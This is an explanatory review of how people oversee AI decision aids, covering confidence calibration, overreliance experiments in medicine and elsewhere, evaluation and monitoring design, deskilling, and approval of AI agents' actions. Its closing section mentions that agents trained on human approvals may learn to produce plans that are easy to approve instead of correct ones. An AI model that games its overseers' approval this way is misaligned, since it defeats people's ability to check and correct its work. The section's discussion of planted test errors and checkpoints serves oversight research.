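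Overall accuracy is the same number for every case, so it can help a hospital decide whether to use the AI, but a radiologist can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. The AI's confidence varies from case to case, but it comes from the same model as the answer, and both can be wrong. Past performance on similar cases is based on real results, but someone has to decide which cases count as similar and find out how they turned out. The figure is also imprecise when there are few similar cases. An AI that was right on eight of ten might have a true accuracy between about 49% and 94%.

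### Calibration

An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(the answer is right | stated confidence is p) = p

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes calibrating trust as adjusting it to match a system's actual reliability. This is hard for people if the system's confidence figures are wrong.

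Suppose an AI gives yes/no answers in 100 cases, showing 90% confidence in each, but is right in only 70. A doctor who is 80% accurate alone sees these answers, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI were 90% accurate, it would be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so the doctor should switch to its answer. At its true accuracy of 70%, it is right in only about 37% of disagreements, so the doctor should keep their own answer. A doctor who believes the display and always switches will get 70 cases right, ten fewer than without the AI.

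An AI can be overconfident at one level and accurate at others, as in this invented example:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| 90% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases at each confidence level. Here it is 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points. A supplier could truthfully report that modest figure without revealing that 90 of the AI's 195 errors carry a 90% label. The buyer needs the whole table, including the number of cases in each row. With 300 cases, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points, but with 30 cases the margin would be about 16. Once the hospital knows the true figure, it can correct the display by showing 70% wherever the model's output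 is 90%.

A confidence display is useful when it separates an AI's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, which good calibration alone doesn't guarantee. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and the display always shows 80%, the display is perfectly calibrated but gives no information beyond the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose the display instead shows 95% on half the cases and 65% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. A doctor who is 80% accurate on both halves can follow the AI on the first, rely on their own judgment on the second, and be right in 87.5% of cases.

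### Five ways of presenting the same AI

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article about physicians, argues for showing how the AI performed on similar past cases. According to its abstract, a study of 272 people found that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar cases did, and was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The study's original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), by four of the same researchers, supports the claim about overall accuracy but not the one about confident errors.

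Lay people recruited online judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. They had ten practice cases first, and learned after every case whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases. One group worked without the AI, and the other four saw its answer. Of those four, one saw only the answer, one was also told that the AI was 80% accurate, one also saw the AI's confidence, and one also saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals.

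The AI was wrong on eight cases. Behzad and colleagues chose four with a case-specific figure below 80%, which was a fair warning, and four with a misleading figure above 80%. The last three columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with the odds for people who saw only its answer.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
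|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (could be chance) | 1.3 (could be chance) |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people somewhat more willing to follow it but hardly changed their scores. Both case-specific displays, confidence and similar cases, raised scores slightly above those of people alone and of the AI alone. Because Behzad and colleagues recruited the no-AI group separately, the fairest comparison is with people who saw only the AI's answer. Compared with that group, people scored 3.5 points higher with confidence and 2.5 points higher with similar cases, though the 2.5-point gain could be due to chance.

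When the AI was wrong, showing people a high figure made them more likely to accept its answer, whether the figure was the AI's confidence score or its performance on similar cases. If 80% of people would have accepted such an answer without a figure, these odds imply that about 88% would accept it with the similar-cases figure and 92% with the confidence score. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

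Across all eight errors, the benefit of the low figures and the harm of the high ones roughly cancelled out. Nearly all the improvement came from people accepting more right answers, so the displays reduced underreliance but not overreliance.

The experiment also can't show which kind of figure is better at exposing errors, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases where both figures fell on the same side of 80%. A buyer would want to know how many of the AI's errors get a low figure. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to predict the AI's errors, and it was only 66% accurate.

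Gurney and colleagues also infer that people learn when to trust an AI through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the AI better. But all participants had the same amount of exposure, so the experiment didn't test this.

A related approach is to tell people in advance where an AI tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), such descriptions helped people classify birds from the start, but in a task with reviews they helped only after people had practiced. People's opinions of the AI did not measurably change.

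Displays of uncertainty can also fail to prevent overreliance. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty about images of possible skin cancers. With the AI's help, people became more accurate on the images the AI got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. Their unaided accuracy ranged from 6% to 90% depending on the image, so their own judgment was useful on some images, but they didn't keep their own answers when those were better.

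### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain in a follow-up to the earlier trial in which flawed ChatGPT advice lowered physicians' scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A control group saw the recommendations alone, and a second group also got a "nudge", a design feature that steers people without restricting their choices.

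The nudge had two parts. An accuracy anchor at the top of the panel showed ChatGPT's score on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, this signal was based on confidence ratings from three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

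Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), as judged by reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in. Qazi and colleagues see the nudge as a scalable way to preserve clinical judgment.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over three cases with right advice and three with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the nudge affected each type of case. If the whole gain came from the wrong-advice cases, physicians improved by about 15 points on those cases, roughly half the drop that flawed advice had caused in the earlier trial. But a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice would give nearly the same average. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, those effects would lower the average score by 2.5 points. A hospital needs the two figures separately before copying the design.

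The light was in effect a second opinion from three models, one of them the same version of GPT that had supplied the advice. It probably worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic. The researchers had planted the errors, and a model that can solve a case should detect a planted error fairly easily. It is much less likely to detect a mistake it would make itself, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The trial also had no group that saw only the anchor or only the light, so we can only guess which one caused the gain. The light seems likelier, because stating the AI's accuracy had so little effect in the income experiment.

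### Uncertainty in the pharmacy

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track where 30 US pharmacists looked while checking prescriptions. For each prescription, the pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in the filled bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. They checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it, and 24 of each 100 contained the wrong medicine.

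With the AI's help, every pharmacist saw a tick or a cross for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Half of them also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the model. A single green peak meant the predictions agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant the model's uncertainty was high.

When the advice was wrong, pharmacists looked at the pills in the bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right. They seem to have noticed a problem, though pills the model gets wrong may also be harder for people to identify. Pharmacists who saw the histogram looked at the pills for 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for those who saw only the ticks and crosses. In about half of the trials with the histogram, it was the last thing pharmacists looked at before deciding.

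Tsai and colleagues also summarize the effects on decisions, which they reported in full in a separate paper. With only ticks and crosses, pharmacists took longer to respond, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy. The histogram sped up decisions and protected pharmacists against wrong advice to approve a misfilled bottle, the error that can harm a patient.

Even so, Tsai and colleagues favour the plainer display because the histogram may overload people, though their results seem to support the histogram. An extra eighth of a second looking at the pills is worth it to catch a wrong medicine, and may be why pharmacists caught it. A stronger reason for caution about the histogram is that the AI was right only 79% of the time in the trial, because the researchers deliberately included many of its errors. Its normal accuracy is 98.46%, so in practice pharmacists would probably see a green peak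 almost every time and might stop looking at the histogram.

### Warning people that the AI can err

A general warning is the easiest reliability display to produce because it needs no data about the case. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people, none chosen for medical expertise. Participants classified images of made-up tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

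The table gives people's error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
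| General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that developers should emphasize an AI's error rate more than its accuracy. The order of the results fits that advice, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. Only the difference between "20% wrong" and no information was reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

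The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but the same warning made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people who never had the AI. After the AI was switched off, the unwarned group made reliably more errors than people who never had it, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, which weakens that evidence.

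The warnings did no obvious harm, since people made about as many errors as before on the samples where the AI was right. But in this task, anyone could see the correct answer by looking carefully. When people can't check the answer themselves, a warning may well lead them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Participants in the first experiment who got no information guessed afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of any group to the true 17%, but they had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. They needed to know that the AI failed on every sample with one particular mix of colours. Its accuracy on similar cases would have been 0%, which they could not have learned from the overall figure of 83%.

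### Four ways a reliability display fails

Miscalibration is the most direct failure, and *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, notes that researchers have done little to explore how it affects users. An evaluator can detect it by grouping past answers by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with each group's actual accuracy. To test whether it misleads people, the evaluator can show them the same wrong answers with and without the confidence display. If people accept more of the errors labelled "90%" when they can see the label, the display is causing overreliance, as it did in the income experiment.

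A high confidence figure can also make people stop checking, even when it is perfectly calibrated. An answer labelled 98% is still wrong one time in 50. In the data, people spend less time on high-confidence cases than on the same cases without a display, and they reject a smaller share of the wrong answers among them (*k*). Less checking doesn't always make decisions worse, because a reviewer improves on answers that are 98% accurate only if they are more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. The evaluator should therefore count both the harms and the benefits of the display. Suppose 1,000 high-confidence cases include 20 wrong answers, and radiologists correct 12 of them without the display and 3 with it. The evaluator can weigh the nine lost corrections against the right answers that radiologists no longer reject.

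A low confidence figure can lead people to reject right advice. In the invented table above, the AI was right in 120 of the 200 cases labelled 60%. If the label led users to reject 80% of the wrong answers but also 70% of the right ones, they would decide only 100 of these yes/no cases correctly, 20 fewer than if they accepted every answer. When this happens, users reject a larger share of right answers (*w*) in low-confidence cases, and their final decisions in those cases are less accurate than they were without the display. Colours may make the problem worse. If a model's usual accuracy is 90%, the rule in the physician trial would show a red light for a recommendation rated 85%, although most such recommendations would be right if the ratings were calibrated.

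Finally, a reliability display can become inaccurate when the cases change. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of routine cases and 70% of complex ones. If 80% of cases are routine, its overall accuracy is 90%. If the hospital becomes a referral centre and only 40% are routine, overall accuracy falls to 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. Separate figures for routine and complex cases would still be correct. A new scanner could make all of these figures wrong, along with the model's confidence. Similarly, the 96% accuracy figure in the heart-sound trial did not help once the AI began to fail.

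When a display of the AI's accuracy becomes outdated, the gap between stated and actual accuracy widens from month to month. If the correct answers arrive late, an earlier sign is that people start to disagree with the AI more often, or that the mix of high and low confidence changes, although harder cases alone can cause both. Replacing "82%" with "Right on 164 of 200 similar cases, January to June 2026" can also help, because it shows users how old the figure is and how much evidence supports it.

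## Testing the interface and watching it in use

Choosing what the screen shows, and when, doesn't tell a designer how well people will decide with it. A comparative test before release gives a first answer, and monitoring afterwards shows whether that answer holds. Published research offers only a partial model for either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 86 compared people working with and without AI. Most studies measured short-term task performance, and few followed what happened to patients.

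### Setting up the comparison

A hospital may want to know whether a redesigned X-ray viewer makes its radiologists less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. It should test the viewer with the people who will use it, from trainees to senior staff, at their usual workstations and with their usual number of cases, time limits and interruptions.

The hospital then randomly assigns radiologists to the current viewer, the new viewer or no AI, and gives all three groups the same cases. The unaided group's results show whether either viewer meets the looser standard of doing no worse than people alone. Testing the stricter standard also requires the AI's own score, which takes almost no extra work to calculate because the evaluator already has the AI's answers. Yet only 36 of the 67 comparative diagnostic studies in Strong's review reported that score.

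Some of the cases must come with wrong advice. The AI's real mistakes on past cases are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The mistakes should include both missed findings and false alarms, and should appear at unpredictable points in the sequence. If every radiologist sees the same eight errors, the result may depend on those eight, so it is safer to draw a different eight for each person from a pool of 40 or more.

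The evaluator reports results separately for right and wrong advice, and decides beforehand what would count as success. For example, the hospital might adopt the new viewer if the share of wrong answers that radiologists accept falls by at least 10 percentage points and the share of right answers they reject rises by at most 1 point. If the rule isn't set in advance, someone can usually find a measure on which the new viewer did better.

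### How many people and how many errors

Suppose radiologists accept 70% of wrong answers with the current viewer, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 55%. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions needed with each viewer is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.55, *n* is about 160 decisions on wrong advice. This assumes that the decisions are independent, which they aren't if one person makes several of them. A trusting radiologist will accept most of the errors and a sceptical one will reject most, so eight decisions by one person tell the evaluator less than one decision each by eight people. To allow for this, the evaluator multiplies *n* by:

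1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of errors each person sees and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If each person sees eight errors and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.4. The hospital then needs 384 decisions with each viewer, or 48 radiologists.

| Errors per radiologist | Radiologists needed with each viewer | Cases per radiologist if 5% of advice is wrong |
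|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 80 |
| 8 | 48 | 160 |
| 16 | 40 | 320 |

Doubling the errors from 8 to 16 doubles everyone's work but reduces the number of radiologists needed per viewer by only eight. The hospital would still need at least 32, however many errors it used. The correlation is a guess until a pilot measures it. With 8 errors, the hospital would need 34 radiologists per viewer if the correlation were 0.1 and 76 if it were 0.4.

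Few hospitals can spare 96 radiologists. If each radiologist used both viewers, about 16 could be enough, because differences in how trusting they are would largely cancel out when each person's two results were compared. But a radiologist who catches several errors with the first viewer may be more suspicious when using the second. Randomizing the order and leaving some weeks between sessions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

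A test large enough to measure how people respond to wrong advice may still be too small to measure how they respond to right advice. If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases, a new viewer that cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 55% corrects 15 more errors. But if it also raises the share of right answers rejected from 5% to 8%, it spoils 27 more correct decisions and does net harm. Detecting that 3-point rise takes about 1,060 independent decisions with each viewer. A test with 48 radiologists reading 160 cases each would yield 7,296 decisions on right advice, but with a correlation of only 0.05 between decisions by the same radiologist, these would be equivalent to about 850 independent ones.

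### Why planted errors make people more alert

People learn how often an AI is wrong partly from seeing it fail. If eight of 80 answers in a test are wrong, a radiologist who notices three or four will reasonably conclude that checking is worthwhile and do more of it. At work, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make about eight errors in 800 cases, and the radiologist might go days without noticing one. A test with many errors therefore tends to overestimate how many of the AI's errors people will catch at work. It may also hide a difference between two interfaces if everyone becomes vigilant with both.

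The cleanest measure is how each person responds to the first piece of wrong advice they see after a long run of correct advice. These first responses are independent, but the hospital would need 160 people for each viewer. A compromise that needs fewer people is to plant eight errors among several hundred cases over a week or two, then compare how often people accepted the first two errors and the last two. If acceptance drops sharply, the early figure is closer to what will happen at work.

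People also behave differently when they know they are in a test and no patient will suffer. The evaluator can't remove this effect, which is one reason to keep measuring after release.

### A stethoscope that few doctors kept using

An interface can do well in a test and still change few decisions, because people at work don't have to use it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to usual care or to an AI stethoscope with training. The device records heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, then reports whether it detects weak pumping of the heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or valve disease.

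After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure no more often than control practices (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each. These covered at most 1.8% of the practices' registered patients, so even an excellent device could hardly have changed the overall diagnosis rate.

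After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Kelshiker, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, explained that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic health records.

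The benefit that the practices missed is harder to estimate. Patients examined with the device received a heart failure diagnosis 2.33 times as often as apparently similar patients in the control practices. But StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, points out that this is no longer a randomized comparison, and that the researchers could link records for only about half of the examined patients. The trial's protocol let clinicians decide when to use the stethoscope. They probably used it when they already suspected a heart problem, and such patients would get more diagnoses with any stethoscope. Two-thirds of the people the AI stethoscope flagged for heart failure turned out not to have the condition, which may also have discouraged doctors from using it.

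Even with that uncertainty, the trial shows that poor usability kept doctors from using a tool, and so from seeing whatever it would have found. Laboratory tests can't reveal this problem, because the researcher hands participants the tool and asks them to use it. A count of uses per clinician in the first few weeks would have revealed it, and a usability questionnaire might have too.

### Wrong scores in child welfare and the courts

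Outside medicine, a software fault made possible one of the best field studies of whether professionals override wrong advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers could decline to investigate those only with a supervisor's approval. For more than a year, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

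Workers investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or offered services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

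The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including correct versions of the inputs that the tool had miscalculated. Anyone who used that information would have investigated more of the underrated reports, whatever score the screen displayed. This is encouraging for designers because it means that people can correct an AI without detecting its faults, as long as they have and use a separate source of evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

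One limit of the study is that it counts a score as wrong if it differed from the score the tool should have displayed, which was itself only a prediction. Workers also still investigated most of the reports that the tool had mislabelled as mandatory, and they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high, except for the highest scores.

Judges who use risk scores have no such records to check, since nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize a 2019 field study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A single statewide override rate would have hidden both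 patterns. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children narrowed slightly.

### Pressures that no screen removes

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after too many have proved false. Suppose software screens 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a dangerous condition. It flags nine of the ten, along with 99 healthy patients, so only one alert in 12 is real. With a stricter threshold, it flags seven of the ten and 20 healthy patients, so about one alert in four is real. If tired nurses act on half of the alerts at the first threshold and 90% at the stricter one, they will reach more of the sick patients with the stricter threshold, about six instead of four or five. A designer can make alerts quieter or group them, but the number of false ones depends on the model, the threshold and how rare the condition is.

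Checking also takes time, which the employer controls. If an AI cuts reading time by a third and the department then gives each radiologist 50% more cases, the working day is as full as before and each case gets a third less attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also say that whoever approves an output should not benefit from its approval.

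Doctors who disagree with an AI may also take a legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists facing lawsuits for missing an abnormality. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of these mock jurors sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed and 78.7% over a missed lung cancer. They were more lenient towards the radiologist when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and also when they knew the AI's error rate.

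Radiologists therefore faced less legal risk when the AI made the same mistake than when they erred alone. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false may well order another scan, because that carries little legal risk and dismissing the flag carries some. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that this will lead to more unnecessary tests. In signal detection terms, fear of a lawsuit lowers the decision criterion (c) for flagged cases, and a better layout won't reverse that.

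The order in which people see the AI's answer may affect their liability, though. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The experiment can't show whether jurors valued the independent first reading or just the second look. Still, it gives hospitals a reason to consider showing the AI's answer only after a first reading, and saving that reading, even where this doesn't improve accuracy.

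These participants read a short description of a case, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors. Bettelheim also notes that there are few real precedents. But a doctor's fear of being sued can affect decisions whether or not courts would behave this way.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

A reviewer can catch an AI's errors only while they can still do the task themselves. Sánchez found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes it. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.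 The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it.

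The study didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI was introduced, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone determined who was examined without AI afterwards. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they had merely changed their habits. Differences between the patients are a weaker objection, because more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate.

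In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but did not measurably improve or decline after it was removed.

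The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when they did others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial may also have been too small to detect a moderate loss. Its planners calculated that 688 colonoscopies per group in each phase would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula used earlier for the X-ray viewer gives about 1,370. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

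If the Polish result is real, it also complicates tests of AI. In 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Some of that 8-point gap could be because doctors who had become used to AI did worse without it, though Zhou cautions that this would depend on each trial's design. A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring how its staff perform before it introduces the AI.

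van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that practising a task less is not harmful in itself, since doctors can turn their attention to other parts of the examination. It becomes unsafe when the AI fails and nobody can take over. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI as two separate figures, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off.

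### What to monitor after release

Software can log every override, so the override rate is usually the first number that a hospital has. An override rate above twice the AI's error rate shows that reviewers are lowering accuracy, but a low one is ambiguous. In this invented example, two departments each review 1,000 yes/no answers:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers | 980 | 900 |
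| AI's wrong answers | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers overridden | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 15 | 15 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 75% | 15% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 90 |

Department A has a good AI and attentive reviewers, while Department B has a worse AI and reviewers who let most of its errors through. Their override rates are identical, and checking the overrides wouldn't distinguish the departments either, because 15 out of 20 were correct in both. The departments differ in the answers that reviewers accepted. A second reader who re-examined 200 accepted answers from each department would expect to find one error in A and 17 in B.

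Planted test cases reveal the difference faster. Of 20 planted errors, A's reviewers would catch about 15 and B's about three. Mitchell and colleagues call such cases canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The software must intercept the decision on a planted case before it affects anyone, and staff should know that the hospital uses such cases. They also have to be rare enough not to change how people work. At one case in 500, a radiologist who reads 300 images a day would see about three a week. Ten radiologists would see about 120 in four weeks, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within 9 percentage points.

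Override rates are more informative when the hospital breaks them down by type of case, patient group, site and hour of the shift. A rate that falls towards the end of every shift suggests fatigue, since the AI doesn't become more accurate as the shift goes on. A rise at only one site suggests that the model may be failing there. The Kentucky study is a reason to compare patient groups even when the overall rate looks normal.

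Time per decision can give an early warning of careless review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer for more complex cases. Shorter times can also come from practice, so they are a reason to check the catch rate rather than proof of carelessness. Another useful sign is whether reviewers open the underlying evidence, particularly when the stakes are high.

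Following up on overrides shows whether they improve decisions, but often some kinds of override are checked more than others. If a doctor overrides a "normal" result from the AI, a scan or biopsy soon shows whether the doctor was right. If the doctor dismisses a warning, the patient may get no further test, and a mistake can stay hidden for years. The hospital can correct for this by arranging follow-up for a random sample of dismissed warnings.

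This monitoring is also surveillance of staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the data to judge employees, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. A radiologist who knows that short reading times look bad can leave the image open without looking at it. Individual figures are also unreliable, because someone who catches six of ten planted errors one month and four of ten the next may not have changed. It is fairer and more accurate to monitor whole departments, and to agree in advance what result would lead the hospital to retrain staff, change the interface or switch the AI off.

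### Approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing records and sending messages, and may ask for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this strains oversight further, because the user has to pursue their own goal while judging each action, often from long logs that appear faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper relies partly on developers' accounts of their own experience, so it doesn't establish how common this is, but the mechanism resembles the complacency researchers have measured with simpler systems.

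Because people can't approve every action, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. For example, an agent might reorganize a draft freely but need approval before it deletes a patient's record or stops a payment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together.

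The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This makes sense only if the evidence of reliability comes from something other than past approvals. An agent whose user has approved 1,000 requests in a row may be very reliable, or the user may have stopped reading them after the first 50. Planted errors can help show which is true, as they do for the two departments. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on such approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve instead of correct ones.
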